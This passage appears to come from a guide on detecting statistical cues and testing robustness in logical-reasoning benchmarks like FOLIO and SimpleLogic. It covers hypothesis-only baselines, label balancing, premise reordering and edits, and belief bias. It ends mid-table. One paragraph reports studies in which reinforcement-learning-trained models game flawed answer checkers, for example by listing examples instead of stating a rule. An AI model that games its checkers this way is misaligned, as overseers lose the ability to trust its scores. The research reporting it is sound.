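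7. Rewrite ambiguous sentences and add missing premises. Then repeat the solver check for every conclusion in the story, since a new premise can change the label of a conclusion that nobody meant to touch.

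## Finding and removing statistical cues

A cue is a pattern across many items, so checking labels one by one doesn't reveal it. To find cues, researchers hide part of each item, train a model called a partial-input baseline on the rest, and measure how often it predicts the correct label. If the model gets labels right without seeing the premises, it can't have deduced those labels.

### Hiding the premises

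The method spread in 2018 through work on natural-language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier on the Stanford corpus, which crowd workers wrote from photo captions, but hid the captions. The classifier used only counts of words and pairs of neighbouring words, yet it scored 67.0%, against 34.3% for always giving the most common label. On MultiNLI, a later corpus with more varied sources, it scored 53.9% against 35.4%.

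The cues came from the workers' habits. To write a false sentence, they often used "nobody" or "no", or said the person in the photo was sleeping. To write one that might be true, they added a purpose, such as "to catch a stick". To write a true one, they replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". Some of these habits probably came from the instructions, because the worked example contained "animals", "outdoors" and the stick. A single sample story could cause the same problem when annotators learn to write logic stories.

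Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, gave a model only the hypotheses from ten data sets. On six of them, it did better than always guessing the most common label. On one, it scored 86.6%, while the best published model that used the premises had scored 80.6%.

On the other four data sets, the model gave the most common label every time. These data sets may still contain cues that the model missed. One of them is SICK, and Gururangan and colleagues cite earlier work in which negation and word overlap strongly predicted SICK's labels.

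The choice of classifier can reverse a comparison. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) measured how well six surface features, such as word count, separate two labels, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. MultiNLI scored 0.641 and the Stanford corpus 0.591, so MultiNLI looks worse. But with a classifier based on word counts, the Stanford corpus looks much worse.

Saxon, Wang and colleagues (2021) found in *PECO* that labels could still be predicted from single sentences in data sets built after 2018, even though the problem was already known. Language models also seem to share writing habits. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), classifiers trained on one model's sentences did much better on other models' sentences than on human-written ones. Mixing text from several models may therefore not hide the cues.

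### Running the test on a logic benchmark

The procedure for a benchmark like FOLIO could be:

1. Split the data by story, so that no story has conclusions in both the training and the test part. If people wrote the stories from templates, split by template too.
2. Train a word-counting classifier and a small language model on the conclusions alone.
3. Train both again on the premises alone.
4. Compare the scores with the share of the most common label in the test part, and allow for chance variation.

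The premises-only test matters most when each story has one conclusion. If every story had one True, one False and one Unknown conclusion, a model that saw only the premises could not exceed one-third accuracy. This protection takes little effort, and FOLIO, with about three conclusions per story, could come close to it.

If a model given only the conclusions scores higher than it would by always guessing the most common label, something in the conclusions predicts the label. This may be the writers' habits or world knowledge, and comparing two kinds of model helps to separate them. A word-counting classifier trained on a thousand conclusions has almost no world knowledge, so a high score from it suggests writing habits. A high score from a large language model given no labeled examples suggests world knowledge. Neither score shows that the models on the leaderboard rely on the cue, only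 that they could.

To find words that predict the label, Poliak and colleagues compute, for each word, the share of its occurrences that come with a given label. If "not" occurs in 40 conclusions and 24 of them are False, its share for False is 60%. Only 35% of all conclusions in FOLIO's test set are False, so "not" is a cue. If "Joey" occurs in a single conclusion, and that conclusion is Unknown, its share for Unknown is 100%, but the name is useless as a cue unless it appears again. Gururangan and colleagues therefore add 100 to every count before comparing words, which keeps rare words from topping the list.

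Han and colleagues report no baseline for FOLIO from a model that sees only the conclusions. They give only the scores for guessing and for always answering True. *Assessing Logical Reasoning Capabilities of Encoder-Only Transformer Models* (2023) describes fine-tuning many small models on FOLIO and three other logic data sets, and compares them only with always choosing the most common label. The models clearly beat that baseline, but a model that had learned statistical cues would have beaten it too.

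In the closest test to a conclusions-only evaluation of FOLIO, Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4 scored 40.0% without the premises. Their prompt included an instruction about equal label proportions, which FOLIO does not have. Without the instruction, GPT-4's distance from chance grew from 6.7 to 9.6 points, which would put its score at about 43%. That is still not clearly above the 38.5% for always answering True, because with 226 test conclusions, chance alone can move a score by about six points in either direction.

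More importantly, GPT-4 had not been trained on FOLIO's labels. On JustLogic it scored 33.7% without the premises, which is chance, while the trained classifier described earlier scored 63.2% from the conclusions alone, so the conclusions contained a cue that GPT-4 couldn't use. GPT-4's 40.0% on FOLIO is therefore little evidence about the writers' habits. A trained classifier would give better evidence, and the 1,204 labelled conclusions in FOLIO's public training and validation sets are enough to run one with a margin of error of roughly three points.

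### BERT on SimpleLogic

Cues can also arise without human habits. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) showed this in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, using BERT, a small language model from 2018, and SimpleLogic, a set of very simple logic problems.

Each SimpleLogic problem gives facts and "if" rules about one person, Alice. For example, Alice is kind and calm. If she is kind and calm, she is happy. If she is happy, she is brave. If she is tall, she is quiet. "Alice is brave" is True because it follows in two steps. "Alice is quiet" is False because SimpleLogic uses the closed-world assumption, which treats anything that can't be proved as false. Each problem uses 5 to 30 adjectives from a list of 150, with up to four rules per adjective and a reasoning depth of zero to six. The wording is fixed, and the meanings of the adjectives don't affect the answers.

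BERT is large enough for the task. Zhang and colleagues set its internal numbers by hand so that each layer carries out one step of reasoning, and this version solved every problem up to depth ten. They then tried to get BERT to learn the task from examples, and had to decide how to draw them. Drawing evenly from all possible problems doesn't work, because more than 99.99% of them have 30 adjectives and 120 rules. They used two other methods:

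- Rule-first sampling draws the number of adjectives, facts and rules, fills them in at random, picks a query and then works out its label.
- Label-first sampling decides which adjectives are True and which are False, and then draws facts and rules that fit. No rule may lead from True adjectives to a False one.

Both methods can produce every SimpleLogic problem, but with different frequencies. Zhang and colleagues generated 560,000 problems with each, 80,000 per depth, and trained a separate BERT on each set. The table shows accuracy in percent:

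| Training data | Test data | Depth 0 | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-first | Rule-first | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rule-first | Label-first | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| Label-first | Label-first | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Label-first | Rule-first | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |

At depth six, the BERT trained on rule-first problems scored 95.5% on problems of that kind but 57.3% on label-first ones, where chance is about 50%. The rules of logic are the same in both sets, so BERT had learned something other than those rules. In the last row, accuracy rises from depth two to depth six, although a reasoner that makes occasional mistakes should do worse on longer proofs.

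Training on both kinds of problem didn't solve this. BERT scored 95.6% at depth six on the mixture, but its score fell to 55.2% when Zhang and colleagues changed label-first sampling slightly so that queries had more alternative proofs.

They conclude that BERT had not learned to reason. That is a little too strong for the rule-first model, which scored 99.3% on label-first problems at depth two. It may have learned to chain a couple of rules and to guess beyond that. Either way, a benchmark designer would have missed the failure completely by drawing the test set from the same generator as the training data.

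### Why the number of rules gives labels away

BERT used the number of rules as one of its cues. In the rule-first data, most queries were provable when a problem had more than 40 rules, and 92.7% were provable at 80 rules.

The chance that a query is provable tends to rise with the number of rules because logic is monotonic, meaning that adding a premise never destroys a proof. If "Alice is brave" follows from five rules, it still follows when there are six, because a reader can ignore the sixth. Suppose a generator fixes the facts and the query and adds random rules one at a time. Each new rule can complete a missing proof but can't break an existing one, so the chance that the query is provable can only rise or stay the same. Real generators also vary the facts and the number of adjectives, which makes the rise less regular, but Zhang and colleagues found it in rule-first, label-first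 and evenly drawn problems.

The number of facts works the same way. A less obvious cue is the average number of adjectives per statement, where a fact counts as one. "If kind, then happy" has two and "If kind, calm and tall, then happy" has four. A problem with 10 facts and 30 rules of three adjectives each averages (10 + 90) / 40 = 2.5. When the average is higher, rules have more conditions and the query is less likely to be provable. Zhang and colleagues argue that there are countless cues like this, many of which would never occur to a person.

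### Balancing, and what it costs

Deleting the items that are easy for a classifier can remove cues but also create new ones. Gururangan and colleagues give the example of deleting every contradiction that contains "no", after which "no" mostly indicates the other labels. Suppose 100 conclusions contain "not", of which 60 are False, 20 True and 20 Unknown. Deleting all 60 False items makes "not" a sign that the conclusion isn't False, whereas deleting 40 of them leaves 20 of each label, so "not" no longer predicts the label. Gururangan and colleagues also point out that the easy items are correct and may contain inferences that a model should learn.

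Balancing discards much of the data when a cue is strong. The rule-first data had 2,322 problems with 80 rules, and 92.7% of them were provable. That leaves about 170 unprovable ones, so a balanced set can keep only about 170 of each label, or 339 problems by Zhang and colleagues' count. At 38 rules the labels were already nearly even, and balancing keeps 6,822 of 6,860 problems. Balancing raises the ratio of 38-rule to 80-rule problems from about 3 to about 20, so the balanced set would contain hardly any long problems.

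To avoid this, a designer has to generate more problems and discard most of them. If a share *p* of the problems has the more common label, keeping the original number of problems after balancing the labels takes 1 / (2(1 − *p*)) times as much data. For *p* = 0.927, this is about 6.8, which matches 2,322 / 339. Balancing every rule count up to 110 would have taken more than 100 times the data, or about 200 hours on a 40-core machine. Zhang and colleagues stopped at 80 rules, which covers 90% of the problems, and needed ten times the data.

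The balanced data did help. These are accuracies at depth six:

| Training data | Rule-first test | Balanced rule-first test | Label-first test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-first | 95.5 | 88.3 | 57.3 |
| Balanced rule-first | 97.0 | 94.4 | 68.1 |

The ordinary BERT lost 7.2 points when the number of rules stopped being informative. Zhang and colleagues attribute the whole loss to this cue, but the BERT trained on balanced data also lost 2.6 points on the balanced test. That test is therefore probably somewhat harder, and the cue may account for closer to five points. The gain on label-first problems, from 57.3% to 68.1%, is better evidence that the cue had interfered with learning, though it is far from a full fix.

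Removing several cues together costs much more, because combinations predict the label better than single features do:

| Problems with | Provable | Data needed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 15 facts | 90.8% | 5.5 times |
| 15 facts, and an average of 2.65 to 2.75 adjectives per statement | 97.5% | 20 times |
| 15 facts, the same average, and 58 rules | 99.1% | 55.6 times |

These are lower bounds, since each row covers only one combination of values and other combinations may be more lopsided. Zhang and colleagues conclude that nobody can remove all such cues from training data.

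The conclusion is less discouraging for test data, because test sets are small. The generator would take about 12 minutes to produce 56,000 problems, from which a designer could pick 1,000 balanced ones. Stories written by hand would take too long even at the smallest factor, 5.5, which would raise FOLIO's 980 hours to 5,390.

Matched pairs, like the two versions of the James story with one premise reversed, take less work for handwritten stories because the designer discards nothing. Every feature that the edit leaves unchanged is balanced between the two labels, including features nobody has thought of.

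### The same argument with three labels

SimpleLogic has no "not", so its premises cannot contradict a query. Every query it labels False would be Unknown under the open-world assumption. The number of rules in SimpleLogic therefore separates True from Unknown, and the argument extends easily to benchmarks with all three labels.

Suppose the only premise is "Priya plays the cello or the violin", and the conclusion is "Priya plays the violin". The label is Unknown. Adding "Priya does not play the cello" makes it True, and adding "Priya does not play the violin" makes it False. Once the label is True or False, further premises cannot change it as long as they are all consistent, because the proof of the conclusion or its negation remains valid.

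This is why Unknown conclusions become rarer as stories get longer in a generator that adds premises at random.

Whether the number of premises predicts the label depends on how the designer gets the conclusions. JustLogic should be free of this cue, because Chen and colleagues build a complete proof of a chosen size for every item, including the Unknown ones. FOLIO's writers chose their conclusions after seeing the premises, so they could write an Unknown conclusion for a story of any length. They may not have done so evenly, but counting the labels for each number of premises would show whether they did. Designers who use random premises can balance the labels within each story, as Sanyal and colleagues did for RobustLR.

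### Models that have never seen the labels

BERT learned its cues from hundreds of thousands of labelled problems. Most models now tested on FOLIO get few or no examples in the prompt, so they cannot learn that a problem with, say, 80 rules is usually labelled True.

Chen and colleagues' results support this for one kind of cue, the set phrases around JustLogic conclusions that reveal many of the original labels. They gave two models conclusions with these phrases intact but with the premises of a different item. GPT-4o-mini always answered Unknown, which is correct when the premises are irrelevant. Llama 3 8B matched the original labels 37.0% of the time, compared with 35.0% for always answering Unknown. Neither model seems to have used the phrases. The experiment can't show whether they used the other cue, the repetition of the conclusion in the premises, because swapping the premises removes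 the repetition.

Han and colleagues' comparison on FOLIO points the same way. GPT-4, with eight examples in its prompt, did much worse on conclusions of depth four to seven than on shallower ones. RoBERTa-large, which they had trained on FOLIO's 1,001 training items, did only slightly worse. They suggest that it had learned to handle long proofs by training on them. But a model that relies on cues would also show little effect of depth, since a giveaway word is just as easy to spot in an item that needs a long proof.

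A model can exploit some cues without training on the benchmark. Anyone who knows what the three labels mean could sensibly guess that a conclusion about Joey is Unknown if the premises never mention him, or could answer from world knowledge. A model may also have learned habits from older data sets in its training text, such as associating "no" with contradiction. For a prompted model, cues that make general sense therefore matter more than the statistical quirks of one generator.

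### Models trained on generated logic problems

The distinction between models that have seen labels and models that haven't has become less clear since developers began training models by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model tries many solutions, and training reinforces whatever leads to the right final answer. Logic problems suit this well because programs can generate and label them without limit. A model trained this way has in effect seen the labels, and if the generated problems contain statistical cues, it is rewarded for guessing correctly from those cues as well as for deduction.

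*Reasoning Core* (2025) describes a training environment that includes three-label first-order-logic problems and uses a theorem prover to check their labels. In one sample problem, the premises include "Lucy is a funny person" and the conclusion is "Lucy is funny". The label is correct, but a solver can find it by matching words. A few such problems do no harm, but checking labels with a prover doesn't show how many there are.

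Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, tried harder to keep cues out. Their generator, ScaleLogic, presents several candidate conclusions, only one of which is provable. It builds a proof of the same depth for every candidate, then damages all but one by deleting a premise or by adding or removing a "not". It picks the damaged premise at random, so the premise's position is not a cue, and it uses invented words for the properties. The total number of rules is not a cue either, because all the candidates share one set of premises.

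A weak cue may remain, because deleting a premise leaves a wrong candidate with one fewer statement. But to use this cue, a model would have to work out which statements belong to which candidate, which is most of the work of finding the proof.

Training on the richest version of ScaleLogic's problems raised average accuracy on eight mathematics and general reasoning benchmarks by up to 10.66 points. The gains were smaller when the problems used only "if" rules. Cues specific to ScaleLogic would not help with mathematics, so the models probably learned something more general, though not necessarily just deduction.

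In *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026), researchers deliberately put flaws in the training data or the answer checker. The models earned more reward than models trained without the flaws, but they learned to exploit the flaws and lost reasoning ability. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) tested released models on problems that ask for a general rule behind some examples. Some answers from models trained by reinforcement learning listed the examples instead, which models without this kind of training didn't do. Helff and colleagues also trained two identical models, changing only the checker, and the shortcut developed only with the checker that accepted such lists.

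None of these studies tests a recent model with Zhang and colleagues' central experiment, which uses two generators that cover the same problems in different proportions. SimpleLogic is still in use. *Causal Reasoning Favors Encoders* (2025) describes a version that replaces the adjectives with random characters. This prevents models from using the meanings of words but doesn't change the relation between the number of rules and the label.

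A developer could also train a model on the phrases and patterns of a public generator. Chen and colleagues note that they can easily replace a leaked JustLogic test set, but a new set from the same generator would contain the same cues. It is safer to test such a model on data from a different generator, as Zhang and colleagues did.

### Features to test

A designer can count most of the following features with a short program, then compare the labels of items that have a feature with the labels of items that don't.

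| Part of the item | Feature | What it may give away |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | "Not", "no" or "never" | False, if writers negate true statements to make false ones |
| Conclusion | Begins with "if", or joins two statements with "and" | True for "if", False for "and" |
| Conclusion | Number of words, or a set phrase around the statement | Any label that the writers or the program treat differently |
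| Conclusion | True or false in real life | The same label, in stories made of facts |
| Premises | Number of premises, rules and facts | Unknown when there are few |
| Premises | Average number of conditions per rule | Unknown when there are many |
| Both | A name or property that only the conclusion contains | Unknown |
| Both | Longest run of words that the conclusion shares with the premises | Unknown when it is short |
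| Both | A premise that is the conclusion with "not" added | False |
| Both | The conclusion states a property that the premises mention only as a condition, without "not" | Never True |
| Origin | Writer, template or generator version | Any label that one source produces more often |

The "never True" row follows from logic. If "happy" occurs only in rules such as "if Alice is happy, she is brave", then all the premises still hold when nobody is happy, so they can't prove that Alice is happy.

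Combinations of features can be much stronger cues than single features, so the designer should also train a small classifier on all the counts together. Decision trees are convenient here because the designer can see which features they use. After each repair, the designer should rerun all the tests in case the repair has created a new cue.

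## Testing finished items by removing, reordering and editing premises

Researchers can test how a model handles a particular item by changing the item's premises and running the model again. Counting words can reveal cues in a data set, but it doesn't show how the model handles each item. Removing the premises leaves the model nothing to deduce from, so it should do no better than guessing. Reordering them doesn't change what they entail, so no answer should change. After an edit, the answer should change only if the label does.

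### Removing the premises

The test without premises by Chen and colleagues, mentioned earlier for FOLIO and LogiQA 2.0, covered five benchmarks. Their prompt contains a question and the possible answers, tells the model to use what it already knows, and includes five to ten answered examples, such as "Doors are solids" (True). They ran the test with GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B, first with the instruction about equal label proportions and later without it. The table shows how far each score was from chance, in percentage points:

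| Benchmark | GPT-4 | Llama 3 70B | GPT-4, no instruction | Llama 3 70B, no instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogiQA 2.0 | 27.1 | 23.3 | 25.4 | 25.0 |
| FOLIO | 6.7 | 10.0 | 9.6 | 8.1 |
| ProofWriter | 3.7 | 8.6 | 2.7 | 4.6 |
| CLUTRR | 2.0 | 5.4 | 0.7 | 9.7 |
| JustLogic | 0.4 | 5.7 | 2.7 | 4.4 |

LogiQA 2.0 fails the test in every column. On FOLIO, Llama's accuracy was 43.3%, compared with GPT-4's 40.0%.

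The CLUTRR row is a reason not to read too much into FOLIO's distances from chance. In CLUTRR, the model reads a program-generated story and chooses from 16 possible answers to say how two invented relatives are related, so it can't know the answer in advance. Yet without the instruction, Llama was further from chance on CLUTRR than on FOLIO. It may have inferred gender from names such as Lorraine, and ruling out the male relations would double the chance of a correct guess. A model can therefore be eight to ten points from chance without knowing any of the facts.

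Without the premises, Llama scored 24.7% on ProofWriter, well below the 33.3% expected by chance. Chen and colleagues suggest that models may be biased against statements that match reality. A simpler explanation is that a statement like "Gary is not red" can't be judged without the premises, so a reasonable answer is often Unknown, and a model that gives it will score according to how many labels are Unknown.

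The right baseline for FOLIO also depends on how a model guesses. A model that picks uniformly at random among the three answers scores 33.3% on average for any mix of labels. On FOLIO's test set, a model that guesses only True or False, equally often, would average 36.5%, and one that always answers True would score 38.5%. GPT-4 is only 1.5 points above 38.5%, and Llama is 4.8 points above it.

The test set may not be the right comparison, because Chen and colleagues don't specify which FOLIO items they used or how many. Nine of the ten accuracies from their original runs end in .0, .3 or .7, as they would with 300 questions per benchmark. FOLIO's test set has only 226 conclusions, so a sample of 300 must include training or validation items, whose mix of labels may differ. With 300 questions, chance can move a score by about 5.5 points in either direction. The FOLIO results are therefore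 compatible with either a small advantage from world knowledge or none.

Individual items can still be answerable from world knowledge. Chen and colleagues cite a FOLIO question about whether the United States won the most medals in the last Summer Olympics. Suppose the premises state that the last games were in Tokyo and that the United States won the most medals there. A model can reach the correct answer, True, either by combining the premises or by remembering the medal table. If we replace "the United States" with "Norway" in both the premise and the conclusion, the label is still True, but only a model that uses the premises gets it right.

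Removing the premises can't show whether a model answers from memory when it has them, because a model that could answer from memory may still read the premises. The test also misses cues that a model hasn't learned, such as JustLogic's set phrases, and cues that depend on comparing the conclusion with the premises.

### Reordering the premises

Han and colleagues shuffled the premises of FOLIO's stories, which changed accuracy by roughly one point in most settings. They conclude that premise order gives models no strong cue to the label. Chen and colleagues found that shuffling the premises in JustLogic raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by 2.8 points and lowered Llama 3 8B's by 3.3.

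Chen, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, found much larger effects. They adapted SimpleLogic, the set of problems about Alice's adjectives, and used nonsense words like "wozz". Each problem needs 4 to 12 rules for its proof and may contain 5 or 10 rules that it doesn't need. They presented the rules in the order in which the proof uses them, in the exact reverse order, and in three orders in between. Every conclusion was provable, and the model had to write out a proof without inventing any facts or rules. The table shows the percentage of correct proofs for problems with 12 needed rules and no others:

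| Model | Proof order | Unrelated order | Reverse order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 96.5 | 82.0 | 84.0 |
| PaLM 2-L | 88.0 | 65.5 | 57.5 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 30.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 16.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 |

All four models did best when they could apply the rules in reading order. In other orders, they often applied the next rule on the page before establishing its condition, and made up the missing fact.

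Different scoring probably explains much of the contrast with FOLIO. In the unrelated order, GPT-4-turbo answered that the conclusion was unprovable in 4.5% of the problems and invented a fact or rule in another 13.5%. The answers with invented steps presumably still reached the right conclusion, so if only the final answer counted, as in FOLIO, GPT-4-turbo would have scored about 95.5% in the unrelated order and 99.5% in proof order. The gap would shrink from 14.5 points to 4.

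The premises in FOLIO's stories also don't necessarily start in proof order. In the story about James and his time management, the last premise is that he does not have more chances of promotion, and the proof uses the rules from the bottom of the list to the top, exactly the reverse of how they are listed. GPT-4-turbo did about as well with premises in reverse order as with premises in an order unrelated to the proof. The stories are also short, averaging about five premises, and Chen, Chi and colleagues found that the effect of order grows with the number of rules.

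Shuffling the premises may also leave a model's answers unchanged when it isn't reasoning, for example if it relies on world knowledge or on the fact that the name in the conclusion doesn't appear in the premises. FOLIO's result is therefore good evidence that premise order isn't a cue, but weak evidence that the models were deducing anything.

Shuffling helps on some items and hurts on others, so small changes in accuracy can also hide larger changes in individual answers. *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models* (2025) found that shuffling a series of witness statements raised GPT-4o's chance-corrected score by about 8 points and lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by about 16. GPT-4o worked from top to bottom in both versions, and in one example the shuffled order happened to suit that approach. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on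 Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) tested puzzles that ask whether a set of conditions can all be true together. Order made a significant difference for every type of puzzle, and shuffling improved results for one, apparently because it separated neighbouring conditions that had suggested a misleading pattern.

*Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports tests of language models on questions designed to provoke typical human mistakes. Reversing the order of the premises significantly reduced these mistakes in most of the models, as it often does in people.

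The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) gives one reason why language models are sensitive to order. In the standard design, a model processes each word using only the words before it, so when it reads a rule, it can't yet take into account a fact that comes later. It can, however, go back to the rule while writing its answer.

Recent models seem less affected by premise order, at least on some tasks. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reshuffled chains of statements about who is in front of or behind whom, which changed the accuracy of GPT models by at most 1.4 points. But in *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026), models that reasoned successfully still had different internal representations for different premise orders, so stable answers don't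 mean that a model treats the premises as an unordered set.

A benchmark designer should report how many answers change after a shuffle as well as the change in accuracy. Running the original order twice also helps, because many models give slightly different answers each time. If 5% of answers change between two identical runs and 6% change after a shuffle, the order hardly matters.

### Edits that keep the label and edits that change it

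A benchmark needs both edits that keep an item's label and edits that change it. A model that ignores an edit and repeats its earlier answer will be right whenever the label stays the same and that answer was correct. A model that changes its answer whenever the wording changes will do well on edits that change the label and badly on the rest.

Sanyal and colleagues used both kinds in RobustLR. Besides adding "and round" to the rule that Erin is kind if Charlie is tall, which makes "Erin is kind" Unknown, they edited the rule in other ways. Charlie is still tall, and the conclusion is the same:

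| Edited rule | Added fact | Label |
|---|---|---|
| If Charlie is tall or round, Erin is kind. | none | True |
| If Charlie is tall and round, Erin is not kind. | Charlie is round. | False |
| If Erin is not kind, Charlie is not tall. | none | True |

The last rule is the contrapositive of the original: it swaps the two halves and negates both, which keeps the meaning the same. RobustLR puts contrapositives in a separate set of logically equivalent rewrites. That set also includes rules that combine two others, such as "if p, then q and r", which combines "if p, then q" and "if p, then r".

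RoBERTa-large scored 0.47 out of 1 on the small logical edits and 0.89 on the equivalent rewrites. T5-11B, a larger model, scored 0.61 and 0.83. A model could score well on the rewrites either by understanding equivalence or by mostly ignoring changes to a rule. The students who took part scored 0.88 and 0.91, so they responded to the edits and weren't confused by the rewrites.

Contrapositives were the hardest rewrites. The students scored 0.81 on them. RoBERTa-large scored 0.79 in one of the paper's tables and 0.40 in another, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Either way, a rewrite with two negations probably tests reading as well as logic.

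### Changing a single fact

*HOLogicBench* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to rules about other rules. In its 1,379 cases about law and university expense claims, a model has to decide, for example, which of two conflicting policies takes priority. This goes beyond first-order logic, which reasons about individuals under fixed rules, but the editing method resembles the paired deletions from FOLIO stories described earlier.

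They selected 250 cases and made two copies of each, changing exactly one fact in each copy. In one copy, the change alters the correct answer (a decisive edit). In the other, it doesn't (a control edit). They kept the rules the same and checked the new answers with a proof assistant, a program that verifies formal proofs. Each model saw the three versions separately, and nothing in the prompts revealed which was which. All figures are percentages:

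| Result | MiniMax-M3, thinking | MiniMax-M3, no thinking | GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original case right | 58.4 | 56.4 | 54.8 |
| Decisive edit right | 62.0 | 54.8 | 58.0 |
| Decisive edit right, when the original was right | 87.0 | 75.9 | 86.9 |
| Answer changed or missing after control edit | 23.6 | 34.0 | 22.8 |
| All three versions right | 47.6 | 38.0 | 42.8 |

On the original cases alone, MiniMax-M3 scored almost the same with and without thinking. The edits widened the gap to nearly ten points, because without thinking the model more often missed a decisive change or reacted to an irrelevant one.

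The control failures, which Wu and colleagues interpret as a sign that models' decisions are fragile, are concentrated in cases the models had trouble with anyway. With thinking, MiniMax-M3 was right on both the original and the decisive edit in 127 of the 250 cases, and it failed the control edit in only 8 of those. The other 51 control failures came from the 123 cases where it got the original, the decisive edit or both wrong. The model therefore seems unstable mainly on problems it can't solve.

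Some of the changes may also be unrelated to the edits. Wu and colleagues ran MiniMax-M3 at a setting that makes its output partly random, and their design doesn't include a second run of the unedited case, so we can't tell how many of the 59 control failures would have occurred without any edit.

### Rewording and distractors

Rewording the premises keeps an item's label if their meaning stays the same. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, fully rewriting the premises lowered GPT-4.1's score by another 9.1 points and GPT-5's by another 11.2, beyond the small effect of reshuffling. These rewrites used converse phrasing, so "Ana is in front of Ben" would become "Ben is behind Ana", which a reader has to convert back before linking it to the next statement in the chain. Drops of that size show that the models' success depended partly on the phrasing.

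The effect of a distractor depends on what it is about. Chen and colleagues added premises that had no bearing on the argument to 350 JustLogic items. The extra text did no overall harm, as accuracy rose by 0.3 points on average across six models, with individual changes between −1.4 and +3.1.

Zheng and colleagues used distractors that resemble the rules in the proof, and accuracy did fall. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2 lost less accuracy than the other models. To check whether longer stories caused the drop, the researchers tested Qwen3-32B, which had lost the most, and found that length had only a minimal effect. The model had difficulty deciding which rules to use.

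Averages can mislead here too. In the study that introduced the front-and-behind test, adding distractors barely changed GPT-5-mini's overall accuracy. But 14.8% of its answers went from right to wrong, and 14.6% from wrong to right. Only a comparison of matched items could reveal that almost 30% of the results had flipped.

### When logic and belief conflict

People tend to accept an argument if they agree with its conclusion and reject it if they don't, whether or not it is valid. Psychologists call this belief bias, or the content effect. Syllogisms are useful for studying it because the same form can have a believable or an unbelievable conclusion:

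| Premises | Conclusion | Valid? | Believable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All mammals breathe air. Whales are mammals. | Whales breathe air. | Yes | Yes |
| All mammals can walk. Whales are mammals. | Whales can walk. | Yes | No |
| All mammals breathe air. Whales breathe air. | Whales are mammals. | No | Yes |
| All mammals breathe air. Lizards breathe air. | Lizards are mammals. | No | No |

In a 1983 experiment, Jonathan Evans and colleagues asked people to judge syllogisms of all four kinds. Participants accepted believable conclusions more often than unbelievable ones, and believability affected their judgments most when the arguments were invalid. Many people would accept the third argument, although its premises would also be true if whales were fish that breathed air.

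Language models make similar mistakes. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) describes earlier work in which models choosing between conclusions favoured the plausible ones regardless of validity. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that models tend to err when a conclusion contradicts common sense.

One of the newest versions of the experiment is a 2026 competition for language systems, described in *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026), a paper on one of the entries. The competition's 960 syllogisms are balanced across the four combinations of validity and believability, so believability does not help predict validity. The score is accuracy divided by 1 + ln(1 + CE), where CE, the content effect, is zero if believability has no influence on the answers.

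This penalty can be severe. If accuracy and the content effect are both in percentage points, a system with 90% accuracy and a content effect of 5 scores about 32, while an unbiased system with 70% accuracy scores 70. If the content effect is instead expressed as a fraction (0.05), the first system scores about 86, which is higher than the unbiased system's score. A designer who borrows the formula should therefore also report accuracy and the content effect separately.

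A benchmark with three labels can detect errors that the competition misses by testing only whether an argument is valid. In the last row of the table, "Lizards are mammals" is Unknown rather than False because the premises don't contradict it. A model that rejects the statement because lizards are reptiles will answer False, which is wrong. In a test of validity, it would answer "invalid" and be marked correct, even though it relied on outside knowledge instead of the premises.

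*Robustness of Neurosymbolic Reasoners on First-Order Logic Problems* (2025) tests LINC, a system that translates stories into formulas for a solver, on a subset of FOLIO stories. Researchers replaced the main nouns in these stories by hand with implausible ones and kept the labels the same. An odd premise can't bias the solver, but it could still influence the language model that writes the formulas, for example by leading it to "correct" the premise.

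Replacing nouns is only safe if the story contains every premise that its labels depend on. In the time-management story, readers assume that James is an employee. Nobody will assume that about a teapot, so if we replace James with a teapot that does not have more chances of promotion, the conclusion that the teapot exercises every week and is good at time management is clearly Unknown. A model that answers False for James and Unknown for the teapot might look biased, but the difference would be due to the missing premise that James is an employee.

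Chen and colleagues checked whether conclusions that are false in real life make JustLogic harder. The sentences in their database are all factually true, so a program can work out which conclusions are factually true. They found no consistent pattern across five models. GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B did relatively worse on factually false conclusions, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 3 8B did about equally well on both kinds, and o1-mini did better on the false ones. They point out that they instruct models in the prompt to ignore prior knowledge, and that the prompt's examples include answers that conflict with the facts.

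It isn't clear whether "conclusion" here means the statement that the argument proves or the one that the model has to judge, and this makes a difference. Suppose a model relies entirely on its beliefs, and look at the True and False items only:

| Statement to judge | Label | Believer's answer |
|---|---|---|
| True in real life | True | right |
| True in real life | False | wrong |
| False in real life | True | wrong |
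| False in real life | False | right |

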